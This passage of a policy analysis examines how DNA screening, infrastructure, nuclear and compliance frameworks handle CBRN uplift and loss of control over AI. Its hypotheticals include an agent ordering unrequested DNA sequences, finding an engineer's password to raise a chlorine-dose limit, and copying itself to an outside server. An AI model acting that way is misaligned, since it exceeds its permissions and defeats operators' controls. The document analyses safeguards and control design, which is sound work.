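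These duties are far easier to audit than a duty to "manage CBRN risks", because an inspector can place a test order and see whether the company stops it. But screening doesn't measure uplift, because the company never learns whether AI helped the customer. It also can't catch someone who uses a chatbot's advice to grow a pathogen taken from nature without ordering DNA. Screening therefore complements the developer's uplift test but can't replace it.

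Biological design tools, which are AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences, can make the matching step less reliable because they can produce a protein that does the same job as a known toxin but has a quite different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues redesigned proteins of concern on a computer and found that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The remaining 3% could still matter a great deal if one working version is enough to cause serious harm.

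Fewer binding rules cover the design tools themselves. A May 2024 federal policy on dual-use research encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens. President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy too. Some developers have taken their own precautions. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA.

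Loss of control has no obvious place in DNA screening. Suppose a university lets an AI agent plan experiments, order supplies and run laboratory robots. If the agent orders a sequence that no scientist requested, the order would probably still pass the synthesis company's customer check, because the company would see a respected customer with a plausible need. The university could close this gap by requiring a named scientist to approve every order and by limiting which machines the agent can operate.

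### Chemical and radiological threats

DNA screening covers only some biological threats, the "B" in CBRN. Nerve agents are small molecules that chemists make without DNA, so DNA synthesis companies never screen their ingredients.

AI can also help design toxic molecules. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reversed a program that normally steers drug designers away from toxic compounds. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and designing a molecule is much easier than producing it safely in quantity. WHO's reported warning about finding bioweapons in hours closely resembles this result, though the result concerned chemical weapons.

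The main international safeguard is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that the treaty relies on controlling toxins, production sites and precursors (the ingredients of a weapon), while AI moves the danger into software. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including new ones, so the article goes too far in placing those outside the treaty's scope. However, the treaty's inspections and trade controls depend heavily on lists of chemicals, which would not include a new molecule. A 2025 paper from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, warns of AI-related chemical risks from governments as well as other groups and calls for regulation to prevent misuse.

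A drug company could satisfy every rule on DNA orders and still have no policy on software that designs toxic chemicals. The equivalent checkpoint for chemicals would be an order for a controlled precursor or a request to a contract manufacturer. The list of precursors would need regular updates, because the software might find a synthesis route that avoids the listed ones.

Radiological weapons fit neither approach. Their main ingredient is radioactive material, which some hospitals keep to irradiate blood and treat cancer. US law requires hospitals to secure the more dangerous sources with measures such as background checks and access controls. Those rules reduce the chance of theft whether or not the thief had help from AI, but they don't cover AI models that explain how to misuse the material.

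### Does the category follow the dangerous material?

The contrast between clinics and laboratories seems at first to show that an industry keeps a risk category when it has the relevant materials or skills. WHO mentions bioweapons in its paper on drug development but not in its clinical guidance. DNA companies have detailed duties for this risk, while hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission have none.

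Hospital laboratories handle dangerous microbes. Hospitals also hold radioactive sources, and often have physicists who understand them, yet the Joint Commission's AI guidance doesn't mention radiological weapons. Having a dangerous material and people who understand it is evidently not enough to bring a category into an industry's AI guidance.

A better explanation is that industries keep the category where someone can stop a particular transaction. A DNA company can refuse an order, but a hospital has no similar chance to stop a chatbot from helping someone build a CBRN weapon. This also fits Czarniawska's account of how ideas spread, since many DNA companies were already screening orders before the 2023 executive order on AI.

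But that history weakens the comparison. Biosecurity specialists had built much of the screening system without any AI framework, so its survival is weak evidence of what the life sciences would have done with NIST's category alone. The clinical documents also had a different purpose. A fairer test would compare two adaptations of the same framework, one for hospitals and one for research laboratories.

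### Hospitals that also run laboratories

University hospitals do both kinds of work, often in the same building. Suppose a scientist at one of them uses a biological design tool to alter a harmless virus so that it can carry a gene into patients' cells. The project could pass several reviewers without anyone examining the tool:

- The hospital's AI committee might consider it outside its remit, because the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI define health AI tools by their role in patient care and the operations that support it.
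- The biosafety committee, which oversees laboratory work with altered DNA, might see the project only after the design is finished.
- The ethics board for human research would concentrate on the people in any later trial.
- The DNA company would check the sequence and find a reputable customer.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide comes closest to covering this case because it has a chapter on research. It also tells hospitals to connect AI governance with their existing committees. Its seven examples include ethics, pharmacy, IT and human research committees, but not biosafety committees. A hospital that used the list as a template could leave out the people most likely to recognize a dangerous design.

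Problems can also arise when a university buys one general-purpose model for both its wards and its laboratories. If the filters are loosened for emergency doctors, they will be loosened for chemistry students too, unless the developer restricts the change. A biosafety officer on the AI committee could ask who will have access before the hospital requests looser filters. The committee could also review design tools when scientists first request them, before there is any DNA to order.

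## How energy, nuclear power and other infrastructure treat them

An equipment failure at a power station, waterworks or chemical plant can kill people off-site. Engineers in these industries were planning for disasters long before AI frameworks existed, so one might expect infrastructure guidance to keep catastrophic-risk categories that guidance for banks and hospitals drops. The US government's work in 2024 is a good test of this, because one department wrote about AI in infrastructure and AI-assisted weapons at the same time.

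### Weapons in one document, infrastructure in another

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 180 days to produce guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure and an analysis of AI and weapons of mass destruction. DHS issued both on April 29, 2024, MeriTalk reported. Critical infrastructure covers 16 sectors, including energy, water, dams, chemicals and nuclear facilities.

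The guidelines use the four functions of NIST's framework, according to SC Media, and DHS (2024) organized their analysis around three types of risk. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had defined these types a few months earlier:

- Attacks using AI: someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical attack or cyberattack on infrastructure.
- Attacks targeting AI systems: someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it does harm.
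- Failures in AI design and implementation: flaws in how people plan, build or run an AI system lead to malfunctions or unintended behavior that harms infrastructure.

CBRN uplift fits only the first type, and only in part, because CISA defined the risk by its target rather than by what the attacker gains from AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a nerve agent and released it in a subway, that would be an attack on the transport system. If he released it in a residential street, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, even though the chatbot had given him the same help.

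Moving the wider danger to a separate analysis made sense for most sectors, since railroads, like banks, are poorly placed to measure how much AI would help someone build a weapon. DHS took on the subject itself, so this looks more like reassignment than omission, although an analysis alone doesn't prevent misuse. Weapons also got more thorough treatment than loss of control in the wider counts of federal documents.

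The split works less well for chemical and nuclear companies. A chemical company is a possible target and a possible supplier of weapon ingredients. Its security manager would have needed the guidelines to prepare for attacks on the plant, and the weapons analysis to prepare for a customer ordering ingredients for a recipe from an AI system.

Loss of control became part of the third type. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists what DHS included in that type: supply chain weaknesses, inconsistent maintenance, too much or too little reliance on AI, statistical bias, and brittleness (a tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions). An agent that disconnected a power line without instructions would fit this type as "unintended behavior". But a utility could address the type by checking for biased or brittle forecasts and never find out whether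 it can stop an agent.

Two features of DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* guidelines favor the catastrophic categories. The guidelines use NIST's definition of safety, which covers danger to human life, health, property and the environment. A utility that applied this definition would have to count harm to its neighbors, which a bank's risk register tends to leave out. DHS also told operators to find out where they depend on AI vendors and to "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly", as quoted by Duo. On that basis, an operator could ask a developer for a specific uplift test.

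### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

The same executive order required the federal agencies that oversee each sector to assess its AI risks within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). Nine agencies had submitted 17 assessments, covering the 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO checked whether the assessments included six activities that it drew from federal guidance and considered basic to any risk assessment.

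| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 did it partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 did it partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and magnitude of harm |
| Identify precautions | 16 | 1 did not |
| Match precautions to risks | 0 | 7 did it partly, 10 not at all |

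None of the 17 assessments met all six criteria. Most described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one identified how likely its risks were, even though likelihood is half of NIST's definition of risk.

GAO traced much of the loss to a single template from DHS. Most of the agencies said they had followed it, and it left out likelihood, level of risk and the matching of precautions to risks. These omissions therefore reappeared in assessments for nearly every sector. A catastrophic-risk category left out of a shared template could disappear in the same way.

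An official who does not know how likely each risk is has no sound way to rank a rare regional blackout against a frequent billing error. If precautions are not matched to risks, even a good one may not be connected to any danger. One assessment listed fail-safe systems and kill switches for use if an AI system was "compromised". That word usually implies an attacker, so these precautions may not cover an agent that goes wrong on its own.

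GAO's audit criteria cover the form of an assessment, not which dangers it names, so an agency could have ignored both CBRN uplift and loss of control and still passed. GAO also withheld which findings belonged to which sector because the assessments might contain sensitive information.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. The deadline is a fair excuse for a first attempt, but the lack of data is a weaker one, since officials can rank risks roughly without knowing their frequency, and CISA invited percentages or rankings in its revised template of August 2024. GAO found that even this version did not fully address likelihood. CISA officials told GAO that another DHS document, a November 2024 framework on who is responsible for AI in infrastructure, covered impact but not likelihood.

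DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the guidance and planned to finish by March 31, 2025. GAO's follow-up page still lists the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of March 31, 2027. DHS attributes the delay to a March 2025 executive order that led it to pause a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while the government reviews its policies.

Little of the 2024 program remains in force. The guidelines were always voluntary, and operators can still use them. But the requirement for annual sector assessments ended when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the month the second round was due.

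### What "nuclear" means to nuclear regulators

The nuclear industry has stricter rules than most sectors, and its regulators have thought in detail about machines that people must be able to stop. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). It creates no requirements, but the NRC presents it as part of its international work on AI.

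"Nuclear" in this paper refers to reactors, other licensed facilities and the materials they handle. The regulators discuss accidents that release radiation, the security of AI systems and the training of reactor operators. They do not mention weapons or their spread to new countries or groups, and a footnote puts AI-assisted hacking of nuclear facilities outside the paper's scope. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators as saying that AI could benefit "safety, security and safeguards". Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting civil nuclear material to weapons, so the regulators were describing AI as a possible help against proliferation.

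The regulators started from nuclear engineering standards and cited NIST's 2023 framework, which has no CBRN category, so they had no CBRN uplift category to drop. The subject is also mostly outside their paper's purpose. A vision model that inspects welds can't explain how to build a bomb, and governments restrict weapons knowledge and material through secrecy laws, export controls and guards.

Someone compiling a crosswalk could still mistakenly match NIST's entry on CBRN to the regulators' paper because both use the word "nuclear". A power company might then answer the entry with evidence that its reactor shuts down safely. That evidence would be valuable, but it wouldn't show whether the general-purpose chatbot in the company's offices helps anyone make CBRN weapons.

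### Loss of control as a question of autonomy

The regulators sort AI systems into four regions based on how independently a system acts and how much a failure could affect safety or security. They don't use the phrase "loss of control" for AI.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no direct effect | Region 1: operators may have more freedom in using it | Region 2: people have less time to step in |
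| Failure could have a serious effect | Region 3: for example, AI that helps design or maintain a safety system; people must check its output thoroughly | Region 4: for example, AI that controls or protects a reactor; it must work, or something more robust must cover for it |

The important difference between regions 3 and 4 is that in region 4, a person might be able to check the AI's decision in principle, but not before it takes effect. Most guidance for banks and hospitals relies heavily on human review, and this scheme identifies where review stops being useful.

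An AI system with a low rating can still make a plant less safe. In the regulators' example, an AI system with no control over the plant studies the turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can trigger a reactor shutdown, which strains the reactor's protection systems.

For dangerous uses of AI, the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC mainly recommend simple safeguards around the AI. A conventional system can restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range, and independent back-ups can take over if the AI fails. Where the consequences of failure are very severe, the regulators say it would be very hard to justify using AI at all.

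They took this approach because, in their judgment in 2024, no method existed for calculating the probability that an AI component would fail, and testing alone could not give much assurance. GAO's findings therefore reflect less badly on the agencies, since nuclear engineers couldn't calculate the missing probability either. Engineers can, however, estimate how often a simple limiter or valve fails. If that device prevents the harm whatever the AI does, the plant's safety case can depend on the device's failure rate.

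The regulators also consider control-room operators, who may stop checking an AI system after seeing it perform well for months and so cease to be an effective back-up. The paper therefore raises the questions of how a plant will recognize that someone must step in, how control will pass to that person and when the AI may resume control. These questions come close to the original meaning of loss of control.

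Regulators in these sectors have redefined loss of control as the unsafe failure of an autonomous component, and have kept most of what applies to deployers. They consider AI that malfunctions, drifts as conditions change or is compromised by an attacker, but not AI that resists shutdown or copies itself elsewhere. That is reasonable for a system that inspects welds, but less so for a general-purpose agent that orders parts and rewrites maintenance schedules.

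### Electricity and industrial control systems

Large American power companies must follow the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by a consultancy that advises such companies, works through what four of these cybersecurity standards would require of AI:

- CIP-002: list the computer systems that matter to the grid, which for AI means knowing where each tool runs and what it connects to.
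- CIP-004: control who has access, including whether an agent can inherit an employee's permissions or gain greater ones.
- CIP-007: track security events, with records of an agent's actions good enough to reconstruct an incident.
- CIP-010: test and approve changes against a recorded configuration, known as the baseline.

These duties cover much of what a deployer can do about loss of control, though the term doesn't appear in them. But they may miss a vendor's update to the model behind an approved tool. The advice on an operator's screen may change while the baseline stays the same, so the update might never go through the company's change process. It would help to have a contract that requires notice of every model update, and to repeat a fixed set of test cases each week to see whether the answers have shifted.

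Ampyx Cyber points out that some AI tools also fall outside the CIP standards but still carry operational risk. For example, an agent that schedules repair crews might have no connection to the grid's control systems but could send every crew to the wrong county during a storm.

In September 2026, NIST published a draft revision of its main security guide for operational technology, the industrial computers that monitor or move physical equipment. Comments closed on November 30. NIST's announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists new material on water systems, freight rail and other subjects but doesn't mention AI among the changes. CISA and allied governments have separately issued recommendations on putting AI into operational technology, according to Breaking Agent's *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure*.

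NIST's planned critical-infrastructure profile doesn't exist yet, and its framework page still offers only a two-page concept note from April 2026. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) describe a profile that would address fail-safe operation, predictable behavior and "graceful degradation", which means a system under stress loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. Their examples include robots with fail-safe controllers and software that alerts human supervisors when conditions turn bad.

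The note mentions neither CBRN uplift nor loss of control, but that isn't evidence that NIST will leave them out, because a two-page plan omits most things. The profile's starting point is better evidence. Sheh and Stanley say the profile will address the qualities of trustworthy AI in NIST's 2023 framework, and they don't mention the twelve risks in the 2024 generative AI profile. The Treasury-backed framework for banks also started from those qualities and ended up with no natural place for CBRN uplift. NIST could avoid this by adding a short section on general-purpose models that refers to the 2024 list.

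NIST's plans for the profile could help with both categories. The profile is meant to reconcile terms that AI specialists and infrastructure engineers use differently, and "nuclear" would be a good candidate. It is also meant to help operators state their requirements to developers, and those requirements should include uplift results.

### What operators now depend on

In January 2024, the federal agencies reported that their sectors were using AI mainly for work that was already partly automated. By 2026, *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, described AI as becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy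 Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026).

The Carnegie paper's opening argument is mainly about dependence on AI. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats since. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI raised a similar concern about "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

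This is the slow form of loss of control. It is more complicated in infrastructure because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply them increasingly need AI. A blackout that shut down a data center could also disable the software operators were using to restore power.

Much of the industry's attention goes to attackers instead. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations and argues that attackers are already using AI to target industrial controllers. The threat is growing, as research reported in October in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) shows that models are improving at such attacks. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing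 to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor it. Dragos sells that monitoring, so Lee has a commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be correct.

Preparing for attacks helps infrastructure companies handle loss of control over AI more than it would help a bank. The coalition wants US policy to emphasize resilience, which means keeping essential services running when something fails. Spare equipment and manual controls are useful whether a foreign hacker or the company's own AI agent caused the failure.

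### A limit on a chlorine pump

An output limit, one of the nuclear regulators' suggestions, shows how much older safety engineering can do. Suppose a waterworks lets an AI agent set the chlorine dose. Too little chlorine lets microbes survive, and too much can make people ill. Engineers put a simple controller between the agent and the pump. It accepts only doses from 1 to 3 milligrams per liter (the figures are invented). Downstream, a separate sensor tests the treated water. If the reading is unsafe, the sensor switches the pump to a fixed dose and alerts an operator.

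| What happens | Effect of the limit | What else the waterworks needs |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty reading leads the agent to request 30 milligrams | Blocks the dose | Repair of the faulty instrument |
| An attacker makes the agent request 30 milligrams | Blocks the dose | A limiter the attacker can't reach |
| The agent keeps the dose at 1 milligram to save money while the river is dirty | None, because the dose is allowed | The separate sensor |
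| The agent finds an engineer's password and raises the limit | None, if the limiter accepts changes over the network | A limit that someone can change only by hand, at the machine |
| The agent copies itself to an outside server | None on the copying, but the copy still can't overdose the water | Network restrictions, and the developer's own tests |
| The agent explains to an employee how to make a poison | None | The developer's uplift test and filters |

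In the first two rows, the limiter works equally well against a mistake and an attack. It would also work against an agent with its own goals, so engineers don't have to settle whether such agents exist. Unlike a kill switch, it acts without anyone having to notice a problem first. For physical harm through equipment the company owns, safety engineering therefore covers much of loss of control under names such as "interlock" and "fail-safe". Barrett and colleagues started from loss of control and analyzed it using STPA, a safety-engineering method.

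Older habits are most likely to fail in the fourth row. Engineers have traditionally designed back-ups for faults that occur by chance, not for people or software searching for a way in. In 2017, attackers put malicious software into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where staff had left a physical key switch in the position that allowed changes. An agent with broad access might find a similar opening while trying to finish its task. The waterworks should therefore keep the key out of the lock and give the agent no account on the limiter.

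None of this addresses the last row. The pump's engineers have no reason to consider what the agent knows about poisons, and office software buyers have no reason to consider the pump. If the same model does both jobs, someone has to ask the developer for the uplift results, but nobody will be prompted to do so by valve tests in a safety file.

The fixed dose is also only a stopgap, because a person has to choose a new one if the river changes. That takes practice, and operators get less of it when the agent does the work. The waterworks could maintain the skill by switching the agent off for one ordinary shift each month and having the operators run the plant by hand.

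## What compliance checklists keep

A waterworks that runs its plant by hand for one shift a month might use the same logbook to help satisfy a cybersecurity standard, an emergency-planning law and an AI framework. Control catalogues show staff which frameworks each record counts toward. They save companies a lot of repeated work, but a danger can disappear from a catalogue when the compilers fold it into a broader control.

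### One control for many frameworks

The Secure Controls Framework is a free catalogue that condenses more than 200 laws, regulations and frameworks into one set of controls, mostly on cybersecurity and data protection. Its July 2026 edition has 1,534 controls in 34 domains, one of which covers AI. Companies can adopt only the controls that apply to them.

Suppose a privacy law, a security standard and an insurer's contract each require a hospital to review who can open patient records. If a catalogue matches all three requirements to a single access control, the hospital can do one review and use the record three times, where three employees might otherwise have run separate reviews. The shared list of controls also saves the catalogue's compilers work. Matching 200 frameworks directly to one another would take a table for every pair, or 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 tables, while matching each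 framework to the shared list takes only 200.

How much a company can rely on this depends on how closely each requirement matches the control it is mapped to, which a plain crosswalk doesn't show. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's more precise method, which includes five relationships borrowed from set theory. The examples below are invented.

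| Relationship | Requirement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: both mean the same | Test AI for bias | Check AI for bias |
| Subset: the control contains the whole requirement and more | Test AI for bias | Test AI for bias and accuracy |
| Superset: the requirement contains the whole control and more | Test AI for bias and accuracy | Test AI for bias |
| Intersecting: each contains something the other lacks | Test AI for bias and accuracy | Test AI for accuracy and security |
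| None: they don't overlap | Test AI for bias | Lock the server room |

Compilers also state whether they are comparing the wording of two items, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. This choice can change the relationship they report. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST items that differ in little more than one word, "users" in one and "individuals" in the other. The items intersect when compared by wording but could be equal when compared by meaning.

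The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* adds a strength score of 1 (nominal), 5 (moderate) or 10 (strong). The score rates how closely two texts match and does not measure how well any company has done what those texts require.

### A weapons test inside a general one

Of the suggested actions in NIST's generative AI profile, GV-1.3-003 bears most directly on CBRN uplift. Before developing a highly capable model, an organization should write a test plan and a policy for responding to the results. It should then test periodically for misuse of CBRN information and for offensive cyber abilities.

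The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (July 2025) classed this action as a subset of AAT-10, the catalogue's general control on AI testing, with a strength of 10. Under AAT-10, a company should have practices for testing the security, resilience and compliance of its AI throughout the system's life. That covers something like NIST's periodic testing, but the control's text doesn't mention weapons, a response policy or a deadline before development begins.

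A drug company that trains its own large model to propose molecules could pass AAT-10 without doing what NIST suggested:

1. Let G be the tests that AAT-10 could cover: accuracy, bias, security, CBRN misuse and offensive cyber abilities.
2. Let N be the tests in NIST's action: CBRN misuse and offensive cyber abilities. Every member of N is also in G, so N is a subset of G.
3. Let D be the tests the company has done: accuracy, bias and security. D is a subset of G too.
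4. D and N have no members in common.

The company's auditor would find a real testing program, with plans, results and signatures, and could reasonably pass it even though nobody had checked whether the model designs nerve agents.

A defender of the mapping could reply that this misreads "subset". By definition, the control contains everything in the requirement, so a company that had met all of AAT-10 would have tested for CBRN misuse. Scarfone and colleagues support this reading when they convert "subset" into another style of mapping. It becomes "integral to", meaning that nobody can achieve the control without the action, so the drug company should fail.

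But every company without a CBRN test plan should then fail too, including one whose only AI sorts spam, and AAT-10's text gives an auditor no grounds for that. The compilers say they compared the results of carrying out the two items, but a company can carry out AAT-10 as written and produce no results on weapons. The label "example of", which Scarfone and colleagues use for one way among several of achieving something, fits better. CBRN testing is an example of AI testing, and a company can do plenty of AI testing without it.

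The mapping can also mislead companies the action was never meant for. NIST warns that actions relevant to developers may not be relevant to deployers, and a bank that buys a chatbot has no reason to write a plan "before developing highly capable models". Its compliance record should mark the action as the developer's job and include the developer's test report. If the bank relies on the mapping instead, its bias tests satisfy AAT-10, which in turn satisfies GV-1.3-003. The record then shows the weapons test as done, so no one has a reason to ask the developer about it.

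Another NIST action, MS-2.6-006, suits the bank better. Under it, organizations check that their systems properly handle queries that could lead to cyberattacks or weapons creation, and NIST lists deployment among the tasks for that group of actions. A bank could do this with a short set of test questions from the developer, which would show whether its filters work but would not measure uplift.

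### Actions that lose their CBRN label

NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. In the Govern part of the profile, 13 actions carry the CBRN tag, but only GV-1.3-003 mentions CBRN in its text. The other 12 are worded generally, so a reader needs the tag to know that NIST meant them to address weapons.

The catalogue's tables have no column for these tags. They reproduce the text of each action and match it to a control, so the link to weapons disappears for all 12. These five show how much of each action survives in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026):

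| NIST action tagged CBRN | A matching control | What the control leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-001: set risk tiers using factors such as malicious use and harm to public safety | None | Everything |
| GV-1.3-007: plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk | AAT-18.1: prioritize, respond to and fix AI risks | Halting the system |
| GV-2.1-004: involve national security professionals where relevant | AAT-01: have effective AI risk policies | The professionals, although another matching control covers contacts with authorities |
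| GV-2.1-005: protect whistleblowers | HRS-15: let staff report suspicious activity without reprisal | Very little |
| GV-3.2-001: strengthen oversight with independent evaluations | AAT-01: have effective AI risk policies | Independence |

The lack of a match for GV-1.3-001 matters because a system's risk tier often determines how much scrutiny it gets. A company that sets tiers without considering malicious use may never send a risky system to the people who would ask about weapons.

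Software that measures coverage by counting matches would hide these losses. Of the 13 actions with the CBRN tag, 12 have at least one matching control, so a dashboard could report 92% coverage even though none of those controls mentions weapons. If the compilers matched the remaining action, GV-1.3-001, to a control, the dashboard could report full CBRN coverage for this part of the profile, even if that control didn't mention weapons either.

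Most of the matches in this part of the table are "intersects with", usually at strength 5. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory method when relatively few relationships are "intersects with", because that label shows that two items overlap but not where. A compliance officer who sees one still has to read both texts to learn which part of the requirement is missing.

### Switching an AI system off

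The catalogue covers loss of control better. Its control AAT-15.2 covers criteria for deactivating an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and requires the company to say who is responsible. This closely follows the override provision in NIST's 2023 framework, so the catalogue keeps the deployer's part of loss of control in a recognizable form.

AAT-15.2 is somewhat weaker than the NIST original, which also called for mechanisms to be in place and applied. A hospital could satisfy AAT-15.2 with a page that lists the criteria and a manager's name, even if the manager had never tried the switch. The page would not help stop an agent that had found a second account to work from, as in the earlier hospital example.

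The mapping makes AAT-15.2 harder to find than it should be. In the profile's action GV-1.7-001, NIST calls for protocols to ensure that organizations can deactivate generative AI systems when necessary. The compilers match this action only to AAT-01, the general control on AI risk policies, so a compliance officer who looked it up would not be directed to AAT-15.2. They link AAT-15.2 to a different action, on measuring risks through exercises such as red-teaming, but with a strength of only 3.

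### "If applicable"

One control in the catalogue, AAT-17.4, does name CBRN weapons. STIGViewer's *Novel Risk Assessment Methods & Technologies* reproduces its text from the July 2026 edition. Companies should use novel methods to evaluate, "if applicable", content provenance (where a piece of content came from), offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN weapons "and/or" other dangerous materials or agents.

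The wording resembles NIST's action MS-1.1-005, which is probably its source. AAT-17.4 is stronger in one respect, because it requires companies to use new methods of measuring these risks, which NIST only suggests evaluating. But the compilers added "if applicable" and "and/or", which are not in NIST's action.

"And/or" lets a company choose one or more of the four subjects, and 7 of the 15 possible combinations leave out CBRN. A media company could claim to have met the control by testing a new watermark for its AI-generated pictures, which would be a sensible choice for that company. The drug company with the molecule model could also claim to have met it by testing the same watermark, without addressing CBRN.

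"If applicable" is also reasonable in principle, since a spam filter doesn't need a weapons evaluation. But the control includes no test of when CBRN is applicable and doesn't assign anyone to decide. In the terms used for the six outcomes, the category is conditional on the company's judgment about itself. The catalogue's fairness control, AAT-10.8, has no such condition. STIGViewer's *AI TEVV Fairness & Bias Assessment* shows that companies should examine the fairness and bias of any AI they are about to deploy. Taken literally, a company must check its spam filter for bias but may decide whether its molecule model needs a weapons evaluation.

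The compilers could fix this by stating when the condition holds. CBRN should count as applicable if a company trains or fine-tunes a general-purpose model, gets a developer to loosen a filter, or connects a model to laboratory equipment. NIST's profile already has a suitable trigger in MP-4.1-008, which also carries the CBRN tag. Under that action, organizations reassess risks when they adapt a model to a new domain. For other companies, a note naming the developer and its latest test would be enough.

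### What changed in 2026

The compilers revised the catalogue twice in 2026. In the March edition they reworded many of the general governance controls, but they still mapped GV-1.3-003 as a subset of AAT-10 with a strength of 10 and listed no applicable control for GV-1.3-001. Neither the 2025 table nor the March 2026 one matches GV-1.3-003 to AAT-17.4, the control that names CBRN weapons, although adding that match would take one more row.

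The main addition in July was a new domain on quantum security, according to the Secure Controls Framework's *SCF 2026.2 Newsletter* (2026). Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption. The compilers created a whole domain for this danger even though it lies largely in the future, so the speculative nature of CBRN uplift can't fully explain why it gets one item in one conditional control. Czarniawska's account explains this better. Security departments already manage encryption, so they have staff who can take on quantum security, but few have anyone who works on weapons.

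### Two other routes: cloud security and ISO/IEC 42001

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The matrix sorts threats into categories such as data poisoning, model theft, insecure supply chains and loss of governance. Most of these concern harm to an AI system or to the company that runs it. CBRN uplift fits poorly, because a model that is secure against theft can still explain how to make a toxin. "Loss of governance" refers to a company's failure to meet its legal and policy duties. This can happen while the AI does exactly what its operators want, so the category differs from loss of control, though a hasty crosswalk might match the two.

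The matrix does, however, show which party is responsible for each control, such as the cloud provider, the model's developer or the company that builds an application on the model. This would help with CBRN uplift, because a control on uplift testing could list the developer as its owner, and the deployer would know whom to ask for the results. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping of GV-1.3-003 has no equivalent feature.

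Many companies instead seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. NIST hosts a table that maps its 2023 framework to the final draft of that standard. Since the 2023 framework has no CBRN category, a company could follow every row of the table without encountering one.

The crosswalk is also of the plain kind, with NIST's items in one column, the ISO clauses in the other and no statement of how well they fit. Some of the matches are loose:

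| NIST's 2023 framework | Matching ISO/IEC 42001 headings |
|---|---|
| Map 3.5: define, assess and document human oversight | Responsible design and development; technical documentation; information for users |
| Measure 2.6: show that the system is safe and can fail safely | Event logs; operation and monitoring; verification and validation; risk assessment |
| Govern 1.7: retire AI systems safely | Operation and monitoring |

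Two of the three headings for human oversight concern documents. Good documentation helps an operator who has to take over from an AI agent, but an auditor who saw only the documents wouldn't know whether the operator could do it. Similarly, a system that keeps event logs may not fail safely, because it can record a failure in detail without limiting the damage.

These headings are short labels for longer clauses, which may cover more than the crosswalk suggests. One clause, on assessing the societal impacts of AI systems, appears repeatedly in the crosswalk and is broad enough to include both CBRN uplift and loss of control. But a company has to think of those risks itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 mostly governs how companies manage AI risks. Two certified companies could therefore have very different lists of risks.

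### Adding a law to the software

Commercial compliance software can bring a catastrophic-risk category directly into a company's system. ServiceNow, a business software company, added California's SB 53 to its AI compliance package in June, according to its *AI Risk and Compliance Content release notes* (2026). Customers can therefore reach that law's definition of catastrophic risk through the package.

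The law's duties fall on developers, so a hospital would be right to mark them "not applicable". But if the software then hid the entry, the hospital would no longer see the danger or the legal duty. A better setting would let the hospital mark the duty as the developer's and attach the developer's published safety policy. This would take little effort, and staff would at least see whether a policy existed.

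### What auditors can ask for

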